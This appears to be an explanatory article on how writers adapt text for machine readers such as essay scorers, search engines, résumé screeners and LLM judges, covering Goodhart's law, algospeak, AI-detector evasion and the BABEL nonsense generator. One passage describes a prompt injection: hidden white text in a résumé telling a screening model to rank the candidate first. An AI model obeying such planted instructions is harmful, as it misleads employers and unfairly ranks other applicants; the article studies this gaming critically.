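# How people reshape their writing when machines are the audience

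## Machine readers and the scores they give

A machine reader is a computer program that scores, ranks, filters or summarizes text in place of a human reader, or before one. Researchers began grading essays by computer in the 1960s, and search engines have ranked web pages since the 1990s. Employers now use software to sort résumés, and trading firms use it to analyze company reports. People whose grades, visitors or job interviews depend on such a program have a reason to find out what raises its score and to write accordingly. Much of the research tries to determine whether this improves the writing or mainly the score. The question has widened in recent years, because AI systems now write text that other AI systems judge.

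### Four machine readers

Automated essay scorers are trained on essays that people have already graded. One example is e-rater, which was built by ETS, the American testing organization behind the GRE and TOEFL exams. The program measures features of each training essay, such as the proportion of grammatical errors and the complexity of the vocabulary, and a statistical model finds the weights for those features that best match the human grades. The program then estimates a new essay's score by measuring the same features and applying those weights. ETS writes in *About the e-rater Scoring Engine* that the engine "doesn't have the ability to read". The engine also flags off-topic or inconsistent responses for review. In *How the e-rater Engine Works*, ETS recommends it for essays graded on the quality of the writing rather than the accuracy of the claims.

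A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a query. Google's guide to how its search works describes three stages. First, programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and download what they find. Other software then analyzes the text, images and tags on each page and stores the information in an index, which is a very large database. When a query arrives, the engine looks up matching pages and orders them by hundreds of factors. Some of these concern the words on the page. A classic formula called BM25, for instance, gives a page credit for containing the query's words, and more credit for rare ones. Other factors lie outside the page. PageRank, which Google's guide to its ranking systems lists among the company's original systems, takes into account the links that other sites make to a page. Because the engine ranks pages in a list, a page can move up only if another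 moves down.

A résumé screener is usually part of an applicant tracking system, the database where an employer keeps its applications. The software extracts the text from an uploaded file and tries to sort it into fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills. It then compares those fields with the job's requirements. Simple versions check for required terms, or let a recruiter search for them. Others calculate how similar the résumé is to the job advertisement, or give both to a language model and ask for a rating. The recruiter may see a ranked list, a score beside each name, or just a shorter list of applicants. A good candidate can do badly in the comparison itself, or because the software made an earlier mistake, such as attaching the dates of one job to the title of another.

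An LLM judge is a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text) that someone has instructed to evaluate a piece of writing. Nobody has to choose features or weights, because the criteria stand in the prompt in ordinary language. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats: the judge rates one response on a scale, picks the better of two, or rates a response against a reference answer. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, add yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and write the whole procedure as

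$$E \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here x is the text under evaluation and C is its context, mainly the instructions. The symbol ⊕ means joining the two into one input, from which the model generates the evaluation E piece by piece. Because the model receives the instructions and the text as a single input, a sentence that a writer puts in an essay or a résumé can also act as an instruction.

### Constructs and proxies

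A construct is the quality that an evaluation is supposed to capture, such as writing ability or fitness for a job. The term comes from psychology, where researchers study things like personality traits that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses that field's definition of construct validity, under which a measurement is valid if it accurately reflects the phenomenon it is meant to measure. A proxy is a measurable feature that stands in for the construct.

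Ellis Page, who led the first large project on computer grading at the University of Connecticut, distinguished between "trins" and "proxes". A trin was a variable of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as the aptness of a writer's word choice. A prox was whatever the computer could measure instead, such as the proportion of uncommon words. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Page acknowledged that the proxes served to reproduce teachers' ratings, without much concern for how teachers arrived at them.

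Page's team had at least four teachers judge 272 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, then used a computer to measure thirty features of each essay. One of those proxes, average word length, correlated with the teachers' ratings at 0.51, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Long words don't make an essay good, but students with larger vocabularies presumably used longer words and also wrote better in ways the computer couldn't measure, so word length helped predict the ratings. If next year's students learned about this measure, they could change "use" to "utilize" and "help" to "facilitate" throughout. The weakest essay might then have the same average word length as the strongest, and the measure would no longer help anyone tell them apart.

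### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists described this problem in the 1970s, independently of each other, as Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out.

Charles Goodhart was a British economist who advised the Bank of England. According to a bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, the first reference to his law is in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks at the time were trying to control inflation through the money supply. Each country tended to target the measure of money with the most stable past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts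 pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as Goodhart's own recollection, describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

McIntyre (2000) repeats one explanation for the tendency Goodhart described. Financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of asset, so a rule about one kind of money gives them a reason to move business into another. McIntyre also credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities, with the shorter version that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger, since Goodhart described only a tendency.

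Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to the problem through his work on evaluating social programs. Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, the organizers of a teaching experiment in Texarkana paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching, but stopped being so when the scores became the goal.

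In *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, the blogger alexwlchan writes that Goodhart's law describes the value of a measure, while Campbell's law describes the social pressure and corruption that the measure causes. In the example of the long words, Goodhart's law covers the grader's loss, since the letter count no longer predicts anything. Campbell's law also covers the harm to the students, who spent their lessons on synonyms and now write worse prose. The distinction matters in practice because a designer can quickly replace a spoiled feature, but the students may keep using long words.

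### The loop between writers and designers

When a machine reader stays in use for years, the two laws operate as a cycle. Google (2009) described one full cycle in a notice about the keywords meta tag, a line in a web page's code, normally hidden from visitors, where the owner could list words describing the page.

1. The machine rewards a feature. In the late 1990s search engines ranked pages only by what the pages themselves contained, and the tag offered a ready-made summary.
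2. Writers supply the feature. Site owners stuffed the tag with keywords, often irrelevant ones, which cost them nothing because no ordinary reader would notice.
3. The feature loses its meaning. A word in the tag no longer showed that the page was about that subject.
4. The designer changes the machine. Google began to disregard the tag, and by 2009 had done so for years.

The bluntest way to fix a feature that writers exploit is to drop it. A designer can also give it less weight. Google still counts the words in a site's domain name, for example, but limits the credit for names that exactly match a query, so that nobody gains much by registering a name like "best-places-to-eat-lunch". Or the designer can keep the feature and forbid the abuse. Google still uses links from other sites in its ranking even though people buy and sell them, but its spam policies prohibit buying or selling links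 to improve a ranking. After any of these changes, writers can study the new version of the machine and start the cycle again.

The sequence does not have to run to the end. The third step depends on how easily a writer can supply the feature without the quality behind it, which researchers study with formal models of gaming and improvement. Adding a keyword to an invisible tag takes almost no effort. If the only practical way to gain a feature were to write a better page, the feature would still indicate quality however many people pursued it. Writers also do not always notice the fourth step. Google published its notice because site owners were still asking about the tag. Its example was an imaginary business owner, Alice, who finds her company's name in a competitor's keywords and wonders whether to worry.

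### Five ways to respond

Writers who know or believe that a machine will read their text can respond in quite different ways. Suppose a nurse named Dana is applying for a hospital job that asks for experience in wound care, and the hospital uses software to screen applications.

- Dana can make the text easier to parse. Her résumé has two columns, which the software runs together into nonsense, so she moves everything into one.
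- She can improve. She works for three months on a ward that treats wounds, and then adds the experience to her résumé.
- She can game the score, by adding "wound care" to her list of skills although she has never done any.
- She can address a command to the machine. In white letters on a white background she types an instruction to rank this candidate first. The white letters are hidden text, which software extracts but a human reader cannot see, and the instruction is a prompt injection, text that someone places in a document to change what a language model does with it.
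- She can avoid the machine's flags. A chatbot wrote her cover letter, the hospital rejects letters that a detector marks as AI-written, and she rewords sentences until the detector passes it.

The single column and the false skill both raise Dana's score without making her a better nurse. The software had been underrating her because it could not read her work history, so the new layout makes her score more accurate, while the false skill makes it less accurate. Avoiding flags may not raise a score at all, but only prevent a penalty or an inspection. Google's spam policies describe an example from the web, in which people create multiple sites to hide that they are producing content in bulk.

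Intent alone does not separate these responses, though rules often rely on it. Google's policy prohibits hidden text whose sole purpose is to manipulate search engines, but permits text that only screen readers can reach if it is meant to help the people who use them. Dana wanted to get past the software in all five cases. Wanting a better ranking cannot be the offence either, because Google (2022) calls search engine optimization, the practice of adapting pages so that they rank higher, "a helpful activity" when it is applied to content made for people. Purpose also cannot be observed directly. When Google's reviewers decide whether a site has published someone else's page merely to help it rank well, they consider the page's design, quality and stated authorship, and whether copies exist elsewhere. Under the policy, none of these factors is necessary or sufficient.

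The text does not settle the matter either, since "wound care" is the same two words whether Dana spent three months on the ward or made it up. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a paper on LLM judges, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call an edit construct-preserving if the correct verdict stays the same and construct-changing if it differs. The class depends on the criterion. A more formal register doesn't change the correct verdict if the judge is assessing whether a claim fits its evidence, but it does if the judge is assessing tone. The size of the edit is no guide, since a two-word change can alter the correct verdict while rewriting a whole paragraph may not. Because the class can't be determined from the text alone, Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide it.

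A sound machine reader should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality being judged unchanged, and change it when an edit alters that quality. Chen and colleagues tested seven LLM judges for both, using scientific claims that might or might not go beyond their evidence. When the researchers set the judges to a comparable level of steadiness, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it for only 31.9% of those that should have. The study covered only one quality, and judges may do better on others, but here they would usually not have penalized a writer for overstating a finding.

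Students can also game a scoring system without meaning to. A student who thinks good writers use long words may copy them from last year's top essays and get a higher score without writing any better or knowing that a computer assigns the grades.

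## Writing on a guess about what the machine wants

Most people who write for a machine reader are guessing at what it rewards, like the student who copies long words. Employers, schools and social media companies rarely publish their scoring rules, so writers rely on experience, rumor and general ideas about what computers are like. Researchers call these informal explanations folk theories. They include beliefs about what earns a reward, such as that an AI recruiter prefers logical people, and about what brings a penalty, such as that TikTok hides videos containing the word "kill". Test takers and job applicants also pick up theories, some of them false, from tutors and career advisers.

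### The AI assessment effect

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) tested whether people present themselves differently when they think an AI will assess them. Their twelve studies, with 13,342 people, mostly compared participants who expected an AI assessor with those who expected a human one. Those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, which the researchers call the AI assessment effect.

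They first surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had taken game-based recruitment tests from the company Equalture. The company had not mentioned whether a person or a program assessed them, but the typical applicant suspected it was mostly a program. The more strongly applicants suspected this, the more they said they had adjusted their behavior, although the correlation was only 0.12.

In a field pilot, the researchers posted two openings for an event planner on Upwork, a site for freelancers. The descriptions were identical except for whether an AI or a human would assess applicants. Applicants had to rate themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical) in a way that would convince that assessor. The 278 applicants averaged 4.41 for the AI-assessed job and 4.02 for the human-assessed one. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the researchers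 could not guarantee random assignment on a public platform, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In Study 1, the researchers asked 513 people to imagine applying to a fictitious college and told each one, at random, that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. They deliberately gave no details of the task. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I would figure things out logically" and "I would go by what felt good to me" on a 7-point scale. Average agreement with the analytical statements was 6.00 under AI assessment and 5.59 under human assessment, a gap of 0.44 standard deviations. For the intuitive statements, the averages were 4.20 and 4.82, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations in the other direction. These are moderate effects, and the two groups' ratings overlapped a great deal.

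Participants' beliefs about the two assessors differed much more than their answers did. They rated whether their assessor cared more about analytical attributes than intuitive ones, and gave the AI 5.79 and the human 4.19, a difference of 1.23 standard deviations. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, this belief accounted for about 0.30 points of the 0.41-point difference in analytical answers.

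Mediation alone cannot prove that the belief caused the answers, so two later experiments tried to change the belief itself. In Study 5a, some participants who expected an algorithm first wrote down reasons why their expectations about it might be wrong. They then presented themselves much as people did for a human assessor. In Study 5b, participants read that it was a misjudgment to think algorithms cannot process emotions and intuition, and wrote down a reason why an algorithm might focus on them. They presented themselves as even less analytical than people who expected a human did. Both experiments are good evidence that the belief matters, though participants in 5b may have taken the instruction as a hint about which answer to give.

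Study 2 used a sample chosen to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,166 people completed it. The effect was stronger among younger people, but participants' knowledge of AI, attitude toward it and daily use of it made no significant difference.

In the pilot and Studies 1 to 3, people only reported what they were like or what they would do. Studies 4 to 6 measured behavior, in that the answers had a consequence. Participants were applying to join a research pool, and the researchers told them, truthfully, that a ranking task would decide who got in. They ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The score is the sum of the four analytical ranks, so it runs from 10 (all four ranked first) to 26 (all four ranked last), with 18 for an even mix.

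| Study | Measure | Expecting an AI | Expecting a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork pilot | Self-report, 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.41 | 4.02 |
| Study 1 | Self-report, agreement with analytical statements, 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| Study 2 | Self-report, 1 (thinking) to 7 (feeling) | 2.54 | 3.00 |
| Study 3, first stage | Self-report, same statements as Study 1 | 5.85 | 5.60 |
| Study 4 | Behavior, rank sum (lower is more analytical) | 16 | 18 |
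| Study 5a | Behavior, rank sum | 18 | 20 |
| Study 5b | Behavior, rank sum | 19 | 20 |
| Study 6 | Behavior, rank sum | 18 | 20 |

The figures are averages for the self-reports and medians for the rankings. The behavioral effects were small but always in the same direction. Study 6 also tested an arrangement that some employers describe to applicants, in which an AI handles the early stages and a human makes the final decision. That group's median was 19, between those of the other two groups. However, a ranking is still a self-description, and nobody in these studies had to do any analysis or write an application letter.

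Study 3 also included people whom nobody was assessing. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. People adjusted their answers for human assessors too, but more than twice as much for an AI. The researchers treat the unassessed answers as approximately true. That seems reasonable, although people may also flatter themselves in an anonymous survey.

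There is less evidence on whether this changes who gets the job. Most participants in Study 3 answered the questions twice, at least four days apart, and some switched from one kind of assessor to the other. The researchers calculated that 27% of participants would have got the job only under AI assessment if an employer required a score above 6. Other cutoffs gave similar patterns, but the researchers chose all the cutoffs, and no employer hired or rejected anyone. Some of the 27% is probably also noise, since people rarely answer the same questions identically twice.

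In the experiments, people moved their self-descriptions by a fraction of a point toward what they thought an AI would favor. The researchers did not establish whether real hiring programs favor such descriptions. De Bellis's summary of the research in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), "We become what we believe AI wants to see", claims more than these results support.

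### Guesses about what gets punished

On social media, software helps decide how many people see a post, and many users worry that it will penalize them. One penalty they fear is a shadowban, in which a platform reduces a user's visibility without telling them. They write "unalive" for "kill", "seggs" for "sex" and "le dollar bean" for "lesbian", hoping that the software won't recognize the word. People call this coded vocabulary algospeak. It has also spread to speech, where there is no software to avoid. In *We are going to kill “unalive”*, the blogger Anil Dash (2026) reports hearing people say "he unalived himself" aloud.

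*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) examines what creators know about the system they are trying to get around. It draws on interviews in the summer of 2022 with 19 TikTok creators, all of whom had used algospeak. Many had worked out their rules by trial and error after TikTok removed a video. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said that TikTok had taken down a video with the word "harassment" written out but allowed the word when it was partly disguised. Some creators added the words "fake body" to videos of people in light clothing, believing that the software would then not count the person as nude. Others whispered words they thought the software might pick up. Not all of the creators thought codes were necessary, and one who talked openly about abortion rights was surprised that others used them.

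The creators thought TikTok had learned to recognize "s3x" as "sex", so people moved on to "seggs", and some expected that to stop working too. Klug and colleagues concluded that algospeak helps creators avoid penalties but often makes it harder to produce good content. The claim about penalties rests on what the creators themselves had noticed. Because the team had recruited people who used algospeak, it heard less from anyone who had tried plain words and had no trouble.

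BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) quotes a YouTube spokesperson as saying that the site has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok gave similar answers. But journalists had already found word filters at TikTok. In 2022 the German public broadcasters NDR, WDR and Tagesschau tested 100 words or combinations by posting comments from several accounts. According to Table.Media's *TikTok filters content in Germany* (2022), 19 of them failed to appear in at least three attempts. DW's *TikTok censoring LGBTQ, Nazi terms in Germany* (2022) lists "gay", "queer" and "Auschwitz" among them. Only the people who posted these comments could see them, and they received no warning. TikTok replied that it automatically filtered potentially harmful comments and that the procedure "was not targeted in this case". It said it had blocked the name of the tennis player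 Peng Shuai because "Shuai" contains "hua", a derogatory term in Austria for sex workers.

TikTok has admitted to other crude filters. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its Creator Marketplace, where brands look for creators, had flagged phrases regardless of word order. In one creator's biography, the software had combined the "die" in "audience" with "Black people" from elsewhere in the text. The Advocate reported that TikTok had restricted some LGBTQ hashtags because of local laws and others by mistake.

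A creator who avoids the word "gay" on TikTok is therefore not being paranoid. But these cases concern comments, biographies and hashtags, and they do not show that saying a particular word in a video makes TikTok recommend the video to fewer people. Creators usually judge that from their own numbers. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a US survey of how people diagnosed a shadowban. The most common sign, used by 44% of those who believed they had been shadowbanned, was a drop in engagement, which a dull video also causes.

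Ibrahim and Girmay found that researchers can make a similar mistake with far more data. They recorded the hourly view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three political topics. When they treated each hourly reading as independent evidence, the sides differed in reach with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, which would normally rule out chance. But successive readings of one video are nearly identical, and political side varies only across a few dozen accounts. When they compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared. They also shuffled the political labels at random to remove any real difference, and the hourly method still produced a significant gap 95% of the time.

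This weakens the claim that TikTok suppresses one political side, but does not refute every version of it. The confidence intervals exclude only gaps above about 0.5, on a scale where 1 would mean every account on one side reached more people than every account on the other. One topic, immigration enforcement, had too few posts to support any conclusion. The study tested political stance rather than individual words, so it does not show whether TikTok suppresses posts that use the word "kill".

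A folk theory can even seem to confirm itself. In August 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in the city, using the phrase as code for the protests because they expected platforms to hide the news. The linguist Adam Aleksic told viewers that there was no evidence of such suppression, BBC News reported. The coded videos spread further than ordinary videos of the protests because viewers enjoyed being in on the secret and engaged with them, but people mistook the difference for proof of censorship.

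### Writing under AI detection

Detectors that estimate whether an AI wrote a text give writers another penalty to worry about. Human readers have also learned to look for signs of AI, and some of the best evidence that writers are reacting comes from their use of individual words associated with it.

In March and April 2024, researchers published lists of words that had become much more common in academic writing since the release of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. Use of "delve" and "intricate" had been rising but began to fall around April 2024, while use of "significant", another word that ChatGPT favors, kept rising. Geng and Trotta suggest that some authors had started to remove the notorious words but did not worry about "significant", which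 people had always used. The paper that singled out "significant" had also attracted fewer citations, so fewer authors would have known to avoid it.

Leiter and colleagues had instead attributed the decline in "delve" to the release of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a different writing style. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and Geng and Trotta reply that a drop caused by a new model would have started later. The timing supports them on that point. Still, they inferred the motive from word counts and did not ask any authors why they had changed their abstracts. The counts cannot show whether authors feared detection software, feared a sarcastic reviewer, or had grown tired of the word.

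Authors kept using AI after they gave up "delve". According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), AI-associated words as a group became much more common after ChatGPT's release, and increasingly appeared together. Of the papers that used "delve" in 2024, 59.3% also used "underscore", compared with 1.3% in 2022. Avoiding the famous words may also have made little difference to detection software. Geng and Trotta ran a detector called Binoculars on samples of abstracts from 2018 to 2025, and its average score stayed the same while the vocabulary changed.

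Students have more to lose, because a false accusation can lower their grades. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) compares what high-school students and teachers write about AI on Reddit. Students brought up detectors significantly more often than teachers did. Some described accusations they had faced, and one had to explain how detectors work in a video meeting with several teachers and school board members. But students often worried before anything had happened. One feared a year of "awful grades" because of mistaken detectors. The posts show that some students are afraid, but not how many rewrite their work because of it, and people who post about detectors are probably more worried than their classmates. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) found no measurable difference between the texts of writers who were warned about detection and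 those who weren't, but its experiment had only 21 writers and could easily have missed a difference.

A student who did want to avoid being flagged would have little guidance. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents from a professional editing service. Each pair was a manuscript by a non-native English writer before and after editing. The share of human-written texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. The same edits raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered those from others. A student who polished an essay to look less suspicious could therefore make it more suspicious, and couldn't tell without knowing which detector the school used.

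### When the guess is wrong

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had people write for a machine and checked whether the changes they made to their writing helped. They paid 208 online workers in the United States to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs. They told half the workers that ChatGPT would judge the captions, and the other half that a graduate student would. They told both groups that good captions were interesting, effortful and accurate, and that each caption in the top 30% for its photograph would earn a dollar.

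Workers who expected to write for ChatGPT wrote longer captions than those who expected a human reader, averaging 251 characters against 229, but spent less time on each, 85 seconds against 94. They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4%, which the researchers took as a sign of outside help. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption, whoever it was for. On average, ChatGPT gave lower scores to the captions written for it than to those written for a human, 6.05 points out of 9 against 6.32.

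The human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, by 5.07 to 4.97, because those captions were longer. After Almog and colleagues adjusted for length, grades from both the humans and ChatGPT were higher for the captions written for a human.

The researchers suspect that the workers who expected a human kept their captions short because they thought people like concise writing. If so, they guessed wrong, since an extra 100 characters raised the human grades by about one point and ChatGPT's by only half a point. But the researchers didn't ask the workers about this, and a wrong guess may not explain the whole result. The workers who expected a human may simply have tried harder, since they rated how happy a high score would make them at 4.41 on a 5-point scale, compared with 4.09 for those who expected ChatGPT.

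The lower scores did not reduce the total bonuses of the ChatGPT group, because each group competed for its own fixed share of prizes. Something similar can happen in any ranking. If every applicant for an event-planning job plays up their analytical side by the same amount, their order stays the same and nobody gains. If only some of them do it, the order changes based on who thinks AI favors analytical applicants, and the employer learns nothing new about their ability to plan an event.

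A wrong guess can also harm readers. The comedian Alex Pearlman told BBC News that TikTok had removed several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on a single day, for breaking a rule he couldn't identify. He began calling Epstein "the Island Man", but found that much of his audience would not know whom he meant. Dash describes a worse side effect for people who set filters to hide posts about distressing subjects. These filters match ordinary words, so if users write "grape" for "rape" to get past a platform filter that may not exist, the post also gets past the filter of a reader who didn't want to see it.

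## Essays written for automated scoring

Students who write for an automated essay scorer have evidence, as well as folk theories, about what it rewards. ETS researchers have published descriptions of the features that e-rater measures, and for more than twenty years ETS and its critics have tried to write bad essays that get good scores.

### How a feature-based scorer adds up a grade

A feature-based scorer turns an essay into a list of numbers and combines them in a formula. Ellis Page's program did this with thirty features in the 1960s, and e-rater worked in much the same way half a century later. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list the twelve features of the 2016 version, which include grammar errors, sentence variety, organization, vocabulary and word length. The score is a weighted sum:

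$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

Each x is the value of one feature, and each b is a weight the developers fitted to human grades. A feature can therefore get a large weight without making an essay any better.

Some scoring features are cruder than their names suggest. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that e-rater calculates organization and development from the number of sections in an essay and their average length. It judges vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words. Essay length does help predict grades, because students who write well in a timed exam also tend to write more.

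Suppose a formula has only three features, with invented weights:

$$\text{score} = -0.5 + 0.004 \times \text{words} + 0.5 \times \text{letters per word} + 0.1 \times \text{rare words per 100}$$

A student writes 300 words arguing that school should start later in the day, then copies two paragraphs to make the essay longer. The student then replaces plain words with long ones, so that "teenagers need sleep" becomes "adolescents necessitate slumber".

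| Version | Words | Letters per word | Rare words per 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 4.4 | 3 | 3.2 |
| With copied paragraphs | 500 | 4.4 | 3 | 4.0 |
| With copied paragraphs and long words | 500 | 5.0 | 10 | 5.0 |

The argument is the same in all three versions, and the last is the worst to read.

Real scorers are harder to game than this one. In 2014 the ETS researcher Isaac Bejar and colleagues tested the second trick on essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. A program replaced up to 5% of the words with longer, rarer synonyms. Cahill and colleagues report that between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. But 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, as Perelman points out, and a determined student could learn more synonyms than that.

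### Experts try to fool e-rater

ETS had already looked for e-rater's weaknesses in a more open-ended way. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. Human readers then graded the same essays. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), which opposes machine scoring, reports that on these essays two human readers came within one point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater came within one point of a human reader only 65% of the time. The experts were trying to cause disagreement, so these figures don't describe an ordinary exam.

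The experts found it easier to raise a score than to lower it. Some essays that repeated whole paragraphs got the top score of 6 from e-rater and very low scores from people. So did some that used key phrases from the question but merely agreed with it instead of analyzing it as instructed. Varied sentence structure, sophisticated vocabulary and signposts such as "on the other hand" also helped. The essays that e-rater underrated had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. A student who wanted a high score from e-rater would therefore have had a reason to replace a subtle transition with an obvious one.

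Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might grade inaccurately if an important exam relied on it alone. ETS later changed the program to flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them straight to human raters, according to a 2014 follow-up by Powers, Burstein and colleagues, also titled *Stumping e-rater*.

### BABEL and the ETS detector

Supporters of automated scoring responded to such experiments by arguing that expert writers could fool the machines but students could not. Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, decided to test this claim with a computer, which he considered less intelligent than any student, as he explains in *BABEL Generator*. In 2014 he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, in four weekly meetings. A user types in one to three keywords,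 and BABEL produces an essay of mostly grammatical but meaningless sentences full of long, rare words. One essay about theatre includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

That essay got a 6. Perelman submitted BABEL essays to a practice website for the GRE, where e-rater alone graded them. Of the 38 essays in his results, 16 scored 6, 18 scored 5 and 4 scored 4. Length seems to have mattered, since the four that scored 4 were the shortest, and 14 of the 16 that scored 6 had at least 950 words. To reach that length, Perelman had generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. Three other scoring programs also gave BABEL essays high scores.

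In the real exam, a trained person also scored every essay. According to ETS's explanation as of 2020, which Perelman quotes, the final score was the average of the human's and e-rater's scores if the two closely agreed. Otherwise a second person read the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human scores. A person would presumably have given the theatre essay a very low grade, and e-rater's 6 would then have had no effect.

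ETS responded to BABEL by building a detector. Cahill and colleagues generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from real exams. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version gave many more 3s on three of the five exam tasks, but its scores for a task that required summarizing two sources did not change. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish BABEL essays from student essays with similar e-rater scores. It correctly classified all 41,260 test essays, which were not used in training.

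The classifier used only features that e-rater already measured. BABEL's words were so rare that its vocabulary values did not overlap with the students' on any of the five tasks. A weighted sum gives an absurdly rare vocabulary more credit than a good one, but the classifier could learn to use that rarity to distinguish BABEL's essays from students'.

A detector also has to avoid flagging honest students' essays. Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 essays from real exams. They report 76 flagged essays in their abstract, but that number covers only the summary task, and their figures for all five tasks add up to 90. Either way, the detector flagged roughly one essay in 5,000. Human graders had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest score or marked them as impossible to score, and the remaining one had a 2. In an important exam, a flag would only send the essay to a second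 person.

Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student could use BABEL during an exam. He had built BABEL to show that e-rater's scores did not depend on what an essay meant. Catching BABEL essays would not stop students from padding their work and memorizing long words, which he expected would keep raising their e-rater scores.

Cahill and colleagues had already conceded that no student was likely to write such text, which also limits what BABEL can prove. BABEL may be less intelligent than a student, but it is much better at producing this kind of text because it can draw on thousands of rare words and never misspells them. To write 950 words in the 30 minutes allowed for each GRE essay, test takers would need to produce more than 30 words a minute without stopping to think, while remembering an obscure word for almost every phrase. Perelman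 showed that an essay can get a high e-rater score without making sense, but not that a student could get a 6 this way. Bejar's results suggest that adding a few rare words usually doesn't raise the score. Coached students have found it more practical to memorize templates.

ETS showed that it could recognize essays generated by one tool, BABEL. Cahill and colleagues noted that an essay with only some nonsense in it might be harder to catch, and they tried a more general measure. They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings, and calculated the average similarity of all pairs of content words in an essay. On four of the five tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only about as cohesive as the least cohesive student essays. On the summary task, the two groups overlapped considerably. The measure would catch an essay that jumps between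 theatre and gravity, but it ignores word order, so a sensible essay would get the same value if someone shuffled its words.

### Measuring how easily a scorer can be gamed

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed testing scorers for these weaknesses before students find them. As Cahill and colleagues describe the method, a researcher takes real answers, alters them as a student trying to game the scorer might, and compares the scores before and after. Higgins and Heilman tried three strategies on three open-source scorers that had done well in a contest for grading short answers: making an answer longer, reusing words from the question, and adding general academic vocabulary. Some of these tricks had large effects, but the scorers differed greatly in how vulnerable they were. Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody could predict a scorer's vulnerability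 from its design alone.

Developers usually evaluate a scorer in another way, by its agreement with human graders. The standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

O is the number of essays that got score i from the human and score j from the machine. E is the number expected by chance, and N is the number of possible scores. The penalty w grows with the square of the disagreement, so a two-point difference carries four times the penalty of a one-point difference. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Developers normally calculate kappa from essays that students wrote in good faith, so a scorer can get a high kappa and still reward copied paragraphs.

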